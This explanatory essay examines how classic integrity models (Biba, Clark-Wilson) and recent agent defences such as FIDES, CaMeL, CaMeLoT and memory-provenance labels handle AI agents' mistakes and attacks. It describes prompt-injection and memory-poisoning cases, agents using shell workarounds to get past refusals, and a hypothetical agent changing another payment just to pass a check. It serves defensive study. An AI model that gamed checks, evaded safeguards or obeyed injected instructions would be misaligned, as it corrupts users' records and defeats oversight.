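A message authentication code can reveal that an attacker altered a payment, because computing the code requires a secret key as well as the data. An attacker without the key has to guess the code for the altered payment, and each guess at a 128-bit code has about a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being correct. NIST's *Integrity authentication* says the code provides assurance that data has not changed since someone created the code.

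Both checks miss error A because a checksum or code can only detect changes made since it was computed. Sorting the ledger produces new files, so the harness has to compute new checksums or codes for them, and it computes them from the wrong figure, 1,420. The key then protects that figure from later tampering.

An agent's mistakes also don't fit neatly into either category. They are less random than disk faults because a model tends to produce plausible values, but the agent in error A isn't looking for a gap in the checks.

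That can change when an agent sees a check fail and tries again. Suppose the harness rejects the sorted files because the payments add up to 5,180 instead of 5,000. The agent might go back to the ledger and restore 1,240, or it might take 180 off another payment, which produces error B. It could do this without bad intent, just by trying to pass the check. The example is hypothetical, but Zhong and colleagues collected real cases of agents using shell workarounds to get past a refusal. So a check that an agent can retry against probably needs to be stronger than one designed for random faults.

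### How researchers on agents draw the line

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 128 papers on agent security, defines integrity as keeping data and control flows trustworthy and "unaltered by unauthorized entities". Read strictly, this definition excludes error A, because the agent was an authorised entity. But the risks the review lists under integrity include hallucinations, model mistakes, unintended actions and data corruption.

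The survey's examples suggest why both appear. It focuses mostly on mistakes that give an attacker an opening. For instance, models sometimes invent names for software packages, and attackers register malicious packages under names that models often invent. A miscopied payment doesn't give an attacker an opening, and the survey contains little about that kind of error. Some of the defences it covers could still help, particularly output guardrails, which check an agent's actions against the user's intent before they take effect.

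A book from October 2026 splits the concept up instead. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish four kinds of integrity:

- Model integrity: nobody has tampered with the model, for example by adding a hidden trigger.
- Output integrity: the generated content is right.
- Provenance integrity: the record from training data to output is complete.
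- Semantic integrity: the model keeps behaving as its developers intended across languages, phrasings and time.

Error A is a failure of output integrity. (Semantic integrity concerns the model's behaviour, not the meaning of a file, although its name sounds closer to silent semantic corruption.) The book describes fabrication as "a normal failure, not an attack", and recommends checking output against the sources and having someone review it before anyone relies on it. Its main example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a court case in which lawyers filed a brief with six invented citations.

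Splitting the term allows a mistake to count as an integrity failure even without an attacker. It also shows that defences against attacks may do nothing to prevent mistakes. In a simulation in the book, several layers of defence reduced injected instructions, but only the check against sources reduced fabrications, from 30% to 12%. Those rates come from the book's assumptions, not from measurements, so they only illustrate the point. Darapaneni and colleagues also separate the responses. Staff log a biased answer and improve the system, whereas a data theft starts the countdown to a legal reporting deadline. If organisations follow that practice, calling a mistake an integrity failure will not by itself trigger an incident response.

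### Intent-to-execution integrity

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) draws the clearest line between honest mistakes and security violations. It compares an agent to a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. An agent should preserve the user's intent just as a correct compiler preserves the meaning of the source code. The paper defines security violations as cases where the effects of an agent's actions depart from that intent "due to attacks".

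Those three words exclude error A. They also fit the comparison poorly, because a compiler that turns 1,240 into 1,420 is faulty whether or not anyone attacked it. Dawn Song, one of the paper's senior researchers, also worked on the survey by Kim and colleagues, which lists model mistakes under integrity. Even papers that share a researcher draw the boundary differently.

Qu and colleagues propose four properties and call the combination *intent-to-execution integrity*. None of the four clearly fails in error A:

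| Property | Requirement | Error A |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction Integrity | Every action stems from an authenticated user's instruction, not from injected content | Holds: the agent wrote the files because the user asked it to sort the ledger |
| Data Flow Integrity | Data in tool calls respects limits tied to its origin, so secrets don't reach the wrong place | Holds: the payments went into the files the user wanted |
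| Judgment Integrity | Decisions serve the user's objectives and resist manipulation by untrusted data | Holds, at least under the paper's formula |
| Tool Integrity | Each skill, plugin or script does only what it declares | Holds: the file tool wrote exactly the text it received |

Judgment Integrity needs a closer look, because an agent that miscopies a payment has in some sense judged badly. The formula is

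*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

Here *q* is the user's request, *d* is the data the agent has to read, and *J* is the agent's decision. The symbol *δ* stands for added content that must not change the decision, such as a sentence of self-praise in a paper the agent is reviewing.

Without outside influence there is no *δ*, so the two sides of the equation are identical. An agent that always copied 1,240 as 1,420 would satisfy the equation whatever anyone added to the ledger, because the equation requires a decision to be stable, not correct.

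The formula can also fail when nobody is attacking. For example, the unrelated files in DELEGATE-52 should have made no difference, but they lowered GPT 5.4's score. Models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent may write 1,240 in one run and 1,420 in the next. The equation then fails even with nothing added, unless one reads *J* as an average over many runs. So whether the formula counts an honest mistake as a violation depends on whether the agent makes it consistently.

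Qu and colleagues argue that the four properties are enough because an agent only reasons, builds tool calls, and runs tools. For each activity, they list the ways an adversary could interfere and show which property blocks them. That argument may hold for adversaries, but a model can put a wrong digit into a tool call when no adversary is involved, so the ledger can be wrong even if all four properties hold.

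To close the gap, the standard would also have to require that the agent's decision is *correct*. This is hard to test for a review score or a product ranking because nobody knows the correct answer beforehand. It is easier for sorting a ledger, because an ordinary program can check whether every payment in the new files matches one in the original. The standard is already demanding, since none of the 11 defences that Qu and colleagues assessed fully provides all four of its existing properties.

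### The model as an insider

Security teams already use the term "insider" for someone with valid access who causes harm, whether by mistake or on purpose. So an agent that miscopies a payment fits the category fairly well.

The comparison with an employee answers the objection about permission, because nobody assumes that an employee with access to the accounts is harmless. It also shows that the cause matters less when a company chooses its controls, since requiring a second signature on large payments helps against a careless clerk, a dishonest one, and an outsider with a stolen password.

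But some of these controls depend on the insider being human. A clerk who might lose a job over a false entry has a reason to be careful, and a model probably has no comparable reason. A second signature is useful because two clerks tend to make different mistakes, but two sessions of the same model share the same weaknesses, so one may well approve the other's error. Darapaneni and colleagues similarly point out that defences built from one family of models tend to fail on the same inputs.

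A stop button for the agent helps only if someone knows when to press it. It could save most of a project from an agent that has started deleting files. But in error A, the agent writes 1,420 in an instant, the file looks normal, and the task has probably finished before anyone compares the figures.

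## What can Biba's integrity levels prevent?

Biba's integrity levels can stop an agent from carrying unreliable data into a reliable file and from changing files it isn't trusted to change. They cannot stop an agent that has read only reliable data from copying it wrongly, so they don't prevent errors A, B and C in the ledger example. Kenneth Biba wrote that the model protects against malicious changes and has little effect on accidental ones when he introduced it in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force.

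The Air Force wanted a computer that people with different security clearances could share. Its secrecy rules controlled who could read a file, but some data needed limits on who could change it. Biba's example is a database of transport routes. Many programs read it for unimportant purposes, but emergency logistics depends on it being correct. A single secrecy level cannot express that nearly everyone should be able to read the database but hardly anyone should be able to change it. Biba therefore gave programs and data a separate *integrity level*, a rank based on how far people trust them to be correct.

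### The three policies

In Biba's model, a running program is a subject, *s*, and a file or other piece of data is an object, *o*. Each has an integrity level, written *i*(*s*) or *i*(*o*). Trusted software called the reference monitor checks every access against these levels. Biba proposed several policies for the monitor to enforce.

Under the *strict integrity* policy, levels never change. Young, in *Modeling Integrity*, gives the two main rules:

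- *s* may read *o* only if *i*(*s*) ≤ *i*(*o*)
- *s* may write *o* only if *i*(*o*) ≤ *i*(*s*)

Under Biba's rules, a program can read data at its own integrity level or above, and write data at its own level or below. A third rule lets a program call another only if the other program's level is no higher than its own, so an untrusted program can't use a trusted one to change data it can't change itself.

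Together, the first two rules stop data from moving to a higher integrity level. If a program *s* reads *o* and then writes *o*′, the rules require *i*(*o*′) ≤ *i*(*s*) ≤ *i*(*o*). The same holds for each later program that passes the data on, so the data never reaches a file with a higher level than its source.

The *low-water-mark* policy allows a program to read anything, but reading can lower its level:

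*i*(*s*) becomes min(*i*(*s*), *i*(*o*))

The rule for writing stays the same. A program's level is now that of the least trusted thing it has read, which limits what it can write afterwards.

The *ring* policy also lets a program read anything, but the program's level stays fixed. The program can keep writing at its own level or below, and it has to make sure that bad input does not corrupt its output. Young says that only the strict policy had much lasting influence, although several recent systems for AI agents work more like the low-water mark policy.

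### One session under each policy

Suppose the ledger has a high integrity level, web pages have a low one, and the agent starts at the high level. The user asks the agent to fill in a missing category for Dale & Sons. The agent reads the ledger, opens the firm's website to see what the firm sells, and then tries to write the category into the ledger.

| Step | Strict | Low-water mark | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
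| Read the ledger (high) | Allowed | Allowed, agent stays high | Allowed |
| Read the web page (low) | Refused | Allowed, agent drops to low | Allowed, agent stays high |
| Write the ledger (high) | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |

Under the strict policy, the agent can't read the page, so it has to ask the user for the category or guess it. It can still write to the ledger. If the agent started at the low level, it could read both sources but could never write to the ledger.

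Under the low-water mark, the agent finds the category but cannot record it. Blocking the write is useful if the page contains false information or a hidden instruction to change a payment. But the monitor also blocks the write if the page is accurate, or if the agent opened it by mistake. The agent's level never rises again, so the agent can't change any ledger entries for the rest of the session, even those unrelated to the website. It could have changed those entries before opening the page.

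Biba called this "rather disagreeable behavior" and saw no way to recover except restarting the program. A restarted agent no longer knows the category, and any note it left for itself would also have a low integrity level.

*Label creep* is the gradual spread of restrictive labels until a system can do little useful work. Language models are especially prone to it because a model normally receives the whole conversation each time it generates text, and there is no simple way to tell which parts influenced the result. To be safe, a harness has to treat every part as an influence.

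Under the ring policy, the agent reads the page and writes the category. If the page contains a hidden instruction and the agent follows it, the policy offers no protection. An ordinary harness without labels offers about as little, because its permissions depend on the file and not on what the agent has read.

Biba also considered allowing the write and lowering the *ledger's* level instead. This shows people that low-level data may have affected the file, but it doesn't prevent the change, and every program that later reads the ledger drops to low as well. Biba thought this unsuitable as a rule, but suggested recording the lowered levels for auditing without enforcing them. For an agent, this audit would list files that web content might have influenced. It would omit a ledger with error A, because no web content was involved.

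### A slip after reading only trusted data

Without the web page, all three policies allow the erroneous write. The agent starts high, reads the high-level ledger and writes 1,420 where it should have written 1,240. The read and the write both satisfy high ≤ high, and min(high, high) is still high. The formulas use only the levels of the agent and the file, not the contents, so the monitor would make the same decision about the correct figure. Errors B and C pass for the same reason.

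So does error D, the payment for chairs that never arrived. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a lecture on Biba's model, points out that a file's level can describe either the quality of its data or its importance. Biba used importance, measured by how much damage sabotage could do, so the ledger can have a high level even if nobody has counted the chairs.

The lecture also explains why this problem does not arise for secrecy. A program cannot leak a secret it has never read, so keeping secrets doesn't require trusting ordinary programs. Protecting integrity does, because a program can introduce bad data without reading any.

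Biba separated threats that come from outside a program from internal threats, which arise when the program itself is "malicious or, more likely, incorrect". Biba left internal threats to program verification, which means proving in advance that the code does what it should. An engineer might do this for a short bookkeeping program, but nobody has a comparable proof that a language model will copy every figure correctly.

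Integrity levels can still limit which files an agent damages by mistake. If an agent that tidies temporary files has a low level and the project's source code has a high one, the agent's mistaken delete command cannot remove the code. Levels might therefore have prevented some of the harm outside the project that Zhong and colleagues describe, provided the monitor also covered shell commands. Levels can't protect the ledger from an agent whose job is to edit it.

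### What level should a model have?

Purdue University describes a program's level as confidence that the program executes correctly, and then asks what "correctly" means. It gives three possible answers:

1. The program produces data of its own level from any input.
2. It does so only when its input is at that level or higher.
3. It produces data as reliable as its input, up to its own level.

The ring policy relies on the first. The low-water mark policy relies on something close to the third, because it assumes that programs can pass on bad data but do not introduce any.

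Language models don't reliably meet any of these standards when they edit documents. In DELEGATE-52, even the best model introduced errors of its own.

An agent's integrity level therefore cannot separate its good edits from its bad ones. Suppose an agent gets 95 out of 100 ledger edits right. If it has a low level because it sometimes makes mistakes, it cannot write any of the 100 to the ledger without *endorsement*, a deliberate check that raises the level of data. If it has a high level because it is usually right, it can write all 100, including the five bad ones. A middle level leads to one of these same two results, depending on whether it is high enough for the ledger.

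Biba's integrity levels can include compartments for areas of work such as logistics or budget control, so an organisation could rank an AI model high for Python and low for accounts. That would fit the gap in performance between Python and most other domains in DELEGATE-52, and it would show where checking is most needed. But within an area, the model's good and bad edits would still have the same level.

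For important records, it is safer to give the agent a low integrity level and require endorsement of its edits. How much safer depends on how well the edits are checked. If approval fatigue leads users to endorse edits without checking them, the agent can change the records as if it had a high level. An organisation can also use certified procedures for endorsement, as the Clark-Wilson model does, to rely less on users' attention.

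### FIDES and the cost of label creep

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system designed to stop *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent will read. FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and gives it a second label for secrecy. When it combines data, the result gets the less trusted label, as with Biba's min, so a model's output ranks no higher than the least trusted data the model has read. Before a tool call with serious consequences, an ordinary program checks that the labels satisfy the policy.

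The researchers first added these checks to a basic agent with one label for the whole conversation, which is essentially the low-water mark. They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings, using GPT-4o. Without checks, 152 injections really succeeded. With them, none did, but the agent also completed far fewer ordinary tasks in three of the four settings. These are the completion rates when nobody was attacking:

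| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Banking shows label creep most clearly. Many of its tasks involve reading a file and following the instructions in it, but reading the file makes the conversation untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment the user wanted. Travel doesn't have this problem because the policy lets many of its tools run in an untrusted conversation as long as they leak no secrets.

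FIDES reduces label creep by storing untrusted data in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading the data. If it needs information from the contents, it can query a second model that has no tools.

FIDES can also restrict the second model's answer to a type such as yes or no, and a policy can then accept the answer even though it came from untrusted data. This works as a form of endorsement because a hidden instruction has little effect if it can change only one bit. The policy can still accept a wrong answer. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of the AgentDojo tests because few of the tasks needed it. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 16% more tasks on average than the basic agent with checks.

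Costa and colleagues say that language models make mistakes even when all their data is trusted, and that the consequences can be similar to those of an attack. FIDES doesn't prevent those mistakes. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction's untrusted description, so the model saw only trusted details such as amounts and dates. It decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password without checking the description. The policy allowed the change because the conversation was still trusted, which was true only because the model hadn't read the description.

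Hiding data in variables might also prevent some copying errors as a side effect. When a model passes on a variable, the harness inserts the stored text exactly, so the model cannot turn 1,240 into 1,420. This helps only when the model does not have to rewrite the data. The tests did not measure this effect.

Microsoft now includes FIDES in its Agent Framework for Python as an experimental feature. Developers can block a file-writing tool from running in an untrusted conversation. After the agent reads one public bug report, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer removes the report from the conversation. Developers can also have the system ask the user for approval instead of blocking the call, although that brings back approval fatigue.

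Microsoft's documentation advises developers to skip FIDES when all inputs come from one trusted source and all outputs go to one trusted destination. An agent that sorts a ledger into files fits that description. The advice makes sense for prompt injection, but the agent can still miscopy a payment.

### CaMeL and its successors

CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, gives two language models different roles, as described in *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026). A planning model writes a short Python program to carry out the user's request, without seeing any untrusted data. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, labels every value with its source and permitted readers, and checks a policy before each tool call. Text on a web page can change a value in the program but can't add a step.

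Later work found gaps in this protection. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected several agents that each used CaMeL. One agent summarised a database of job applicants and put the summary into its instructions to another. The second agent treated the whole message as coming from its user, so an instruction hidden in the database made it email the applicants' details to an outsider.

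The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with separate channels. Agents completed fewer tasks with the extra protection, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

Labels can also fail to reflect how untrusted data affects a program's decisions. Suppose a program sets a payment's category to "Supplies", then changes it to "Events" if an untrusted email mentions a party. If the email doesn't mention one, the category stays "Supplies" and keeps its trusted label, even though the email determined the outcome. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains that this happens because CaMeL updates a variable's label only on the branch the program takes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) also finds that labels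 have to follow a program's decisions as well as its data to be safe for every plan.

CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the planning model's program before it runs. A tool called a model checker searches the program's possible paths for rule violations. For example, a rule might require approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. The check can catch some of the model's own mistakes, since a missing approval step breaks the rule whether an attacker or the model caused it.

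Wrong values are harder to catch because of how CaMeLoT ranks them. It treats values that the planning model writes directly into the program as trusted, but ranks the quarantined model's output lowest, below a web page, even though the two can be the same model. Peters-Gill and colleagues used GPT-5.2 for both. This ranking makes sense against attackers, because only the quarantined model reads hostile text. But if the user asks for a payment of 1,240 and the planning model writes 1,420 into the program, the wrong amount counts as trusted, and a rule against payments with untrusted amounts would let it through.

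### Context-to-Execution Integrity

Labels can also apply separately to each part of an action, as in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), which covers agents that edit code and use other tools. For example, an agent may use an error log from an untrusted source to decide which file to repair, but not to choose the tool or mark the repair as approved. Context-to-execution integrity is separate from the similarly named intent-to-execution integrity of Qu and colleagues.

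Before the file name from the log can be used, trusted code checks that it is an allowed path in the project. The result, a *typed release*, endorses only that field. A separate validator must approve the content of the edit. The system then binds the approved change to the exact action and the current version of the project, and blocks the change if any of these is later altered.

Santos-Grueiro tested the design in 400 coding episodes. No unauthorised action got through, and the agents completed 231 tasks safely. In 73 episodes the system could not parse the model's output, and in 61 it did not authorise the change. In the remaining 35 (about 13% of the 266 authorised runs), the system ran the change but the agent still failed the task.

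Some of those 35 changes may only have been incomplete, so they don't give a rate of corrupted files. They do show that an edit can pass every authority check without accomplishing its task, and Santos-Grueiro explicitly leaves the quality of the work outside the system's guarantee. The validator could also test for mistakes. One that compared every payment before and after the edit would catch error A, but one that checked only file names and permissions would approve it, and the system would then ensure that the agent wrote the edit exactly as approved, including the wrong figure.

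### Labels that stay with an agent's memory

Many agents save notes for later sessions, which can hide where information came from. If an agent summarises a web page, the summary may later look like the agent's own knowledge. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, calls this laundering and proposes a system that records the origin of each note when the agent saves it. In this system, anything the agent derives from an untrusted source stays untrusted, however often the agent rewrites it.

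An untrusted note can still lead to an action such as a payment if two independent trusted sources confirm the relevant value or the user authorises that exact action. In tests with eight models, undefended agents carried out the attacker's action in 84% of direct attacks and 68% of laundered ones. Louck's system reduced both to 0%. Its task completion fell from 96% to 77% when it could not confirm values through trusted sources. These results depend on the system labelling each source correctly.

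Louck ranks the agent's own notes between untrusted and trusted data, but the rule for actions allows an action if no untrusted notes influence the value. An agent that reads 1,240 in a trusted ledger and remembers it as 1,420 can therefore use the wrong amount.

*ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) applies Biba's low-water mark to an agent's memory and treats the model itself as one of the least trusted inputs. Whatever the model writes therefore stays at the lowest level until the owner approves it, either directly or in advance. Before an important tool call, the harness also checks that values such as the payee come from a sufficiently trusted source, so the model can't use a payee it made up.

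This rule could stop some honest mistakes, although Hu and colleagues designed it against attacks. Suppose the agent records each payment through a tool with separate, checked fields for the payee and the amount. The harness would refuse 1,420 in error A and both wrong amounts in error B because none of those figures appears in the original ledger. Error C would pass because the agent swapped two payees who are both in the ledger. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a model can still use a wrong value if it comes from a trusted source.

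The protection would be harder to use if the agent wrote each file as one block of text. Because the model would have composed the whole block, a harness that checked the text would need the owner's approval for every file, including the correct ones. Hu and colleagues have not yet built ClawMMU, but they plan to measure how often it would need approval.

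## How far does the Clark-Wilson model fit an AI agent?

The Clark-Wilson model fits an AI agent best when the agent's output counts as raw input, which a certified program must accept or reject before it reaches the real records. It fits badly if the agent itself acts as a trusted program, because nobody can certify that a language model always leaves the data correct. Clark-Wilson also depends on dividing work between people, which protects the data less when one language model reviews another, since models often make the same mistakes.

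David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, published the model in 1987. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) reprints the paper with the findings of a workshop where 38 specialists examined it. Clark and Wilson argued that military computer security concentrated on keeping secrets, while businesses cared more about preventing fraud and error. They wanted to prevent any user, "even if authorized", from changing data in a way that loses or corrupts the company's assets or accounts. They also noted that threats may be intentional or accidental. Their goal therefore covers errors A, B and C in the ledger, all of which Biba's rules allow.

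### Two ideas from bookkeeping

The first idea is the *well-formed transaction*. Users may change data only in set ways that preserve its integrity. Before computers, bookkeepers wrote in ink and corrected a mistake by adding a new entry, so an erasure was a sign of fraud.

Double-entry bookkeeping is the paper's main example. Every transaction has two parts that must balance. When a company writes a cheque, it makes an entry in the cash account and a matching entry in accounts payable, which records what the company owes. Anyone can later test whether the two sides agree. If an agent wrote 1,420 on one side and the other still showed 1,240, the test would catch error A, but it would miss the error if the agent wrote 1,420 on both sides. Participants at the workshop also noticed that a system can be in balance and still contain an error.

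The other idea is *separation of duty*, which the 1987 paper calls segregation of duty. Suppose a company buys chairs. One person authorises the order, another records the delivery, a third records the invoice and a fourth authorises the payment. If one person did all four jobs, they could order from an invented company and pay it, and the books would balance even though nothing had arrived.

Clark and Wilson use separation of duty to protect external consistency, since a computer usually has no sensors to check its records against the outside world. In comments they wrote after the workshop, they say that it detects errors as well as fraud. In error D, the ledger records chairs that never arrived, and a person whose only job was to record deliveries would probably have noticed.

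### The nine rules

The formal model has two kinds of data and two kinds of procedure:

- A *constrained data item* (CDI) is data whose correctness the system must protect, such as the ledger.
- An *unconstrained data item* (UDI) is data not yet under protection, such as whatever a user types.
- A *transformation procedure* (TP) is a certified program that carries out a well-formed transaction. Only TPs may change CDIs.
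- An *integrity verification procedure* (IVP) tests whether the CDIs are in a valid state. In accounting, this means balancing the books and reconciling them with the outside world.

The argument for the model works like mathematical induction. An IVP first confirms that the data is valid. If every TP turns valid data into valid data, the data remains valid after any number of TPs. Nine rules make this argument hold. People have to establish the certification rules (C) by examining a particular application, while the computer applies the enforcement rules (E) automatically.

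| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| C1 | Every IVP must properly establish that all CDIs are valid at the time it runs. |
| C2 | Every TP must turn valid CDIs into valid CDIs. A security officer specifies which CDIs each TP may work on. |
| C3 | The permissions in E2 must separate duties properly. |
| C4 | Every TP must write enough to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct what it did. |
| C5 | A TP that takes a UDI as input must make only valid changes or none at all, whatever the UDI contains. |
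| E1 | Only a TP certified for a CDI may change it. |
| E2 | The system must keep a list of which user may run which TP on which CDIs, and allow nothing else. |
| E3 | The system must authenticate every user who tries to run a TP. |
| E4 | Only someone who certifies TPs may change these lists, and that person may not run what they certify. |

Clark and Wilson wanted to move as much of the work as possible from certification to enforcement, because certification is complex and error-prone and people have to repeat it after every change to a program. They add in a footnote that TPs must run one at a time, or appear to, because the data may be invalid halfway through a change.

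The workshop called the model a useful first approximation but found it neither complete nor fully consistent. One group seriously doubted that the induction argument would hold for anything larger than a toy system. Agents make that argument even harder to sustain, and how much harder depends on their role in the model.

### The agent as a transformation procedure

An agent that writes directly to the ledger acts as a TP, so it must meet rule C2. Given any valid ledger and any instruction, it must leave the ledger valid. Nobody knows how to show that a language model does this, and the failures in DELEGATE-52 and the Word tests are evidence that the models tested don't.

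One could object that this standard is too strict. Clark and Wilson later explained that by "certification" they meant any procedure acceptable in the context for assuring that a program works correctly. Perhaps a good enough benchmark score could count as certification.

The induction argument, however, holds only if every step succeeds. If an agent leaves the data valid after 99% of its edits and its failures are independent, the chance that 100 edits in a row all succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An organisation might accept that for meeting notes, but it would then have an estimate of how likely the records are to be valid, which is useful but much weaker than the model's guarantee.

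Ordinary programs have bugs too, but a bookkeeping program normally does the same thing each time it gets the same input, so a programmer can reproduce a bug and fix it. A language model may copy 1,240 correctly in testing and write 1,420 the next day. The supplier may also replace the model, and certification then has to start again.

A more promising option is for the agent to write a short program that makes the edit, and for someone else to certify the program. Certification still needs more than a few successful tests. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), agents wrote 69 programs to the same specification, for a missile interceptor. Of these, 48 passed all 200 acceptance tests, but 21 of the 48 failed at least once on a million further inputs, and the worst failed 10,469 times.

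Agents also tend to run their programs as soon as they have written them. This breaks what Clark and Wilson call perhaps the most basic rule of separation of duty, that whoever creates or certifies a transaction may not execute it on real data. In DELEGATE-52, GPT-5.4 often ran code it had just written, and nobody certified the code first.

### The agent as a user

In the Clark-Wilson model, people are users, who can reach the data only through TPs and don't need to be certified themselves. An agent can also be a user. The harness would give it a fixed set of certified TPs and no other way to change the ledger.

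For the sorting task, the agent might have one procedure that assigns a category to a payment and another that writes one file per category. The second procedure copies payees and amounts straight from the ledger, so the agent never types them and cannot commit errors A, B or C.

The operating system can enforce this arrangement, and UC Davis' *Lecture 8* (2026) describes how to do so in Unix. Each TP belongs to its own locked account, which nobody can log into, and runs with that account's privileges. Only these accounts can change the records. An agent's shell commands then could not write to the ledger directly, which would close the loophole that Zhong and colleagues describe. This protection fails if the agent has administrator privileges, because an administrator can act as any of the locked accounts.

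This arrangement limits the agent to tasks that somebody has written a procedure for. Assigning a category is easy to turn into a procedure, but rewording a paragraph is not. A procedure that could replace any text with any other would allow rewording, but also every error the arrangement was supposed to prevent.

A permitted call can also be wrong. The agent might assign the leaflets to Events instead of Supplies, and the procedure would accept this because Events is a real category. The database professional flashdba gives another example in the blog post *Transactions Assume Intent. Agents Don’t Guarantee It*. An agent that handles supplier payments blocks an invoice because it looks like a duplicate, not knowing that the supplier resubmitted it for a partly fulfilled order. The agent has permission, the database stays consistent and the log records a normal transaction, but the supplier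 doesn't get paid. flashdba argues that databases have always relied on a person to make sure each change is sensible.

That is probably too generous to people, who also block the wrong invoices. Clark and Wilson added separation of duty because they didn't rely on each user being right. Still, the example shows that certified procedures limit the kinds of change an agent can make but don't ensure that it chooses correctly.

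A long series of permitted calls can also produce a result nobody wanted. The workshop's specialists asked whether a group of well-formed transactions is itself well formed, and many considered this the hardest part of assuring a system. Clark and Wilson's model can express a required order of steps only by storing a record of progress in a CDI and having each TP check it. Such problems have more chances to occur when an agent makes hundreds of calls in a session.

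### The agent's output as unconstrained input

Even when an agent is in the user role, the values it passes to a procedure are not yet trustworthy. UC Davis treats numbers typed at a bank's keyboard as UDIs, which a TP must validate before using them. Everything an agent produces, including a whole rewritten file, can be treated the same way. The agent writes a proposal to a separate place, and a certified program, or gate, either accepts it into the real records or rejects it.

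Rule C5 covers this case by requiring the gate to behave properly for "any possible value" of its input. The gate's certification therefore doesn't depend on which model wrote the proposal or how often that model makes mistakes, so an organisation can switch models without certifying the gate again.

This is also the main practical advantage over Biba's model, which leaves endorsement to a trusted person or process. Clark and Wilson objected that this put data entry, the most common thing a computer system does, outside the security model. In their model, people certify the method that upgrades data rather than each item. A person could examine the gate once and let it handle a thousand edits, instead of approving each one.

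#### What the gate has to check

For the task of sorting the ledger, a gate would need to do at least the following:

1. Take its description of the permitted change from the user or a trusted program. If the agent could write its own permission, it could permit its own mistakes.
2. Confirm that the ledger hasn't changed since the agent read it. Otherwise, an agent with an old copy could erase someone else's work.
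3. Check that every payment in the original appears exactly once in the new files, with its payee, purpose and amount still together.
4. Check that each payment is in the file for its category and that nothing else has changed.
5. Save all the new files and the log entry together, or save none of them.

The third check has to compare whole entries to stop errors A, B and C. Comparing only the total would let B through, and comparing only the list of amounts would let C through. Error D passes every version of the check because the false entry was already in the ledger.

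A gate this thorough nearly does the job itself. The ledger already lists a category for each payment, so a short program could sort the payments without an agent. An agent is useful when the task needs judgement, for example when some payments have no category yet. The gate can then ensure that the agent picks a category from the list and changes nothing else, but it can't check whether a payment for "chairs" belongs under Equipment or Events.

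The same limit is more serious for prose. Suppose a user asks an agent to reword one paragraph of a budget report. A gate can keep the rest of the report unchanged and require the new paragraph to keep every figure, but it can't guarantee that the new wording means the same as the old. Whether the gate meets C5 therefore depends on what the organisation counts as valid. Someone can certify the gate if the organisation only requires the figures to stay the same. If the meaning must stay the same, a strict reading of C5 would require the gate to reject every rewording, because nobody has a program that reliably tests for this.

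Several recent systems have a similar structure. In *Mnemosyne* (2026), a model can only propose an action, and the surrounding software commits it if it satisfies a set of declared constraints. The system guarantees only those constraints, so it would accept a wrong amount unless a declared constraint excluded it. *Cordon* (2026) holds back an agent's changes until they pass validation, with rules about secrets, untrusted input and undoing failed changes. REVGUARD, from Chen and colleagues, is a working gate for document edits.

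| Role of the agent | Deciding rule | Errors A, B and C | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation procedure | C2 | Can happen | Nobody can certify the model |
| User of certified procedures | E2 | Cannot happen if the procedures copy the entries | No free-form editing, and a permitted call can be wrong |
| Source of unconstrained input | C5 | Stopped if the gate compares whole entries | The gate tests only what someone can specify |

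The last two arrangements work well together. An organisation could use certified procedures for payments and other structured records, and put a gate in front of documents that need free-form editing. In both cases, somebody still has to judge the choices that the software can't check.

### When one model reviews another

A common way to check those choices is to have a second model review the first one's work. This resembles separation of duty, but Clark and Wilson say that principle works unless employees collude, and that auditors routinely certify systems on the assumption that they have not.

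The review can fail even if the two models don't collude. If both misread an instruction in the same way, the reviewer approves the mistake. For honest mistakes, the review therefore relies on the models' errors being independent rather than on the absence of collusion.

Giving two agents separate accounts doesn't make their errors independent. Clark and Wilson worried that one person might register as two users and approve their own work. Similarly, two agents can have different names, accounts and permissions but run on the same model. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) warns that agents may also approve their own requests by routing them through each other.

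Louck traces the rule that a value must be confirmed by two trusted sources to Clark and Wilson's separation of duty. In Louck's system, sources count as independent if they use separate authenticated channels or belong to separately run organisations. This makes it harder for one attacker to pose as both. It does less to prevent honest mistakes, because two organisations can copy the same wrong figure from the same invoice.

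#### The cost of shared errors

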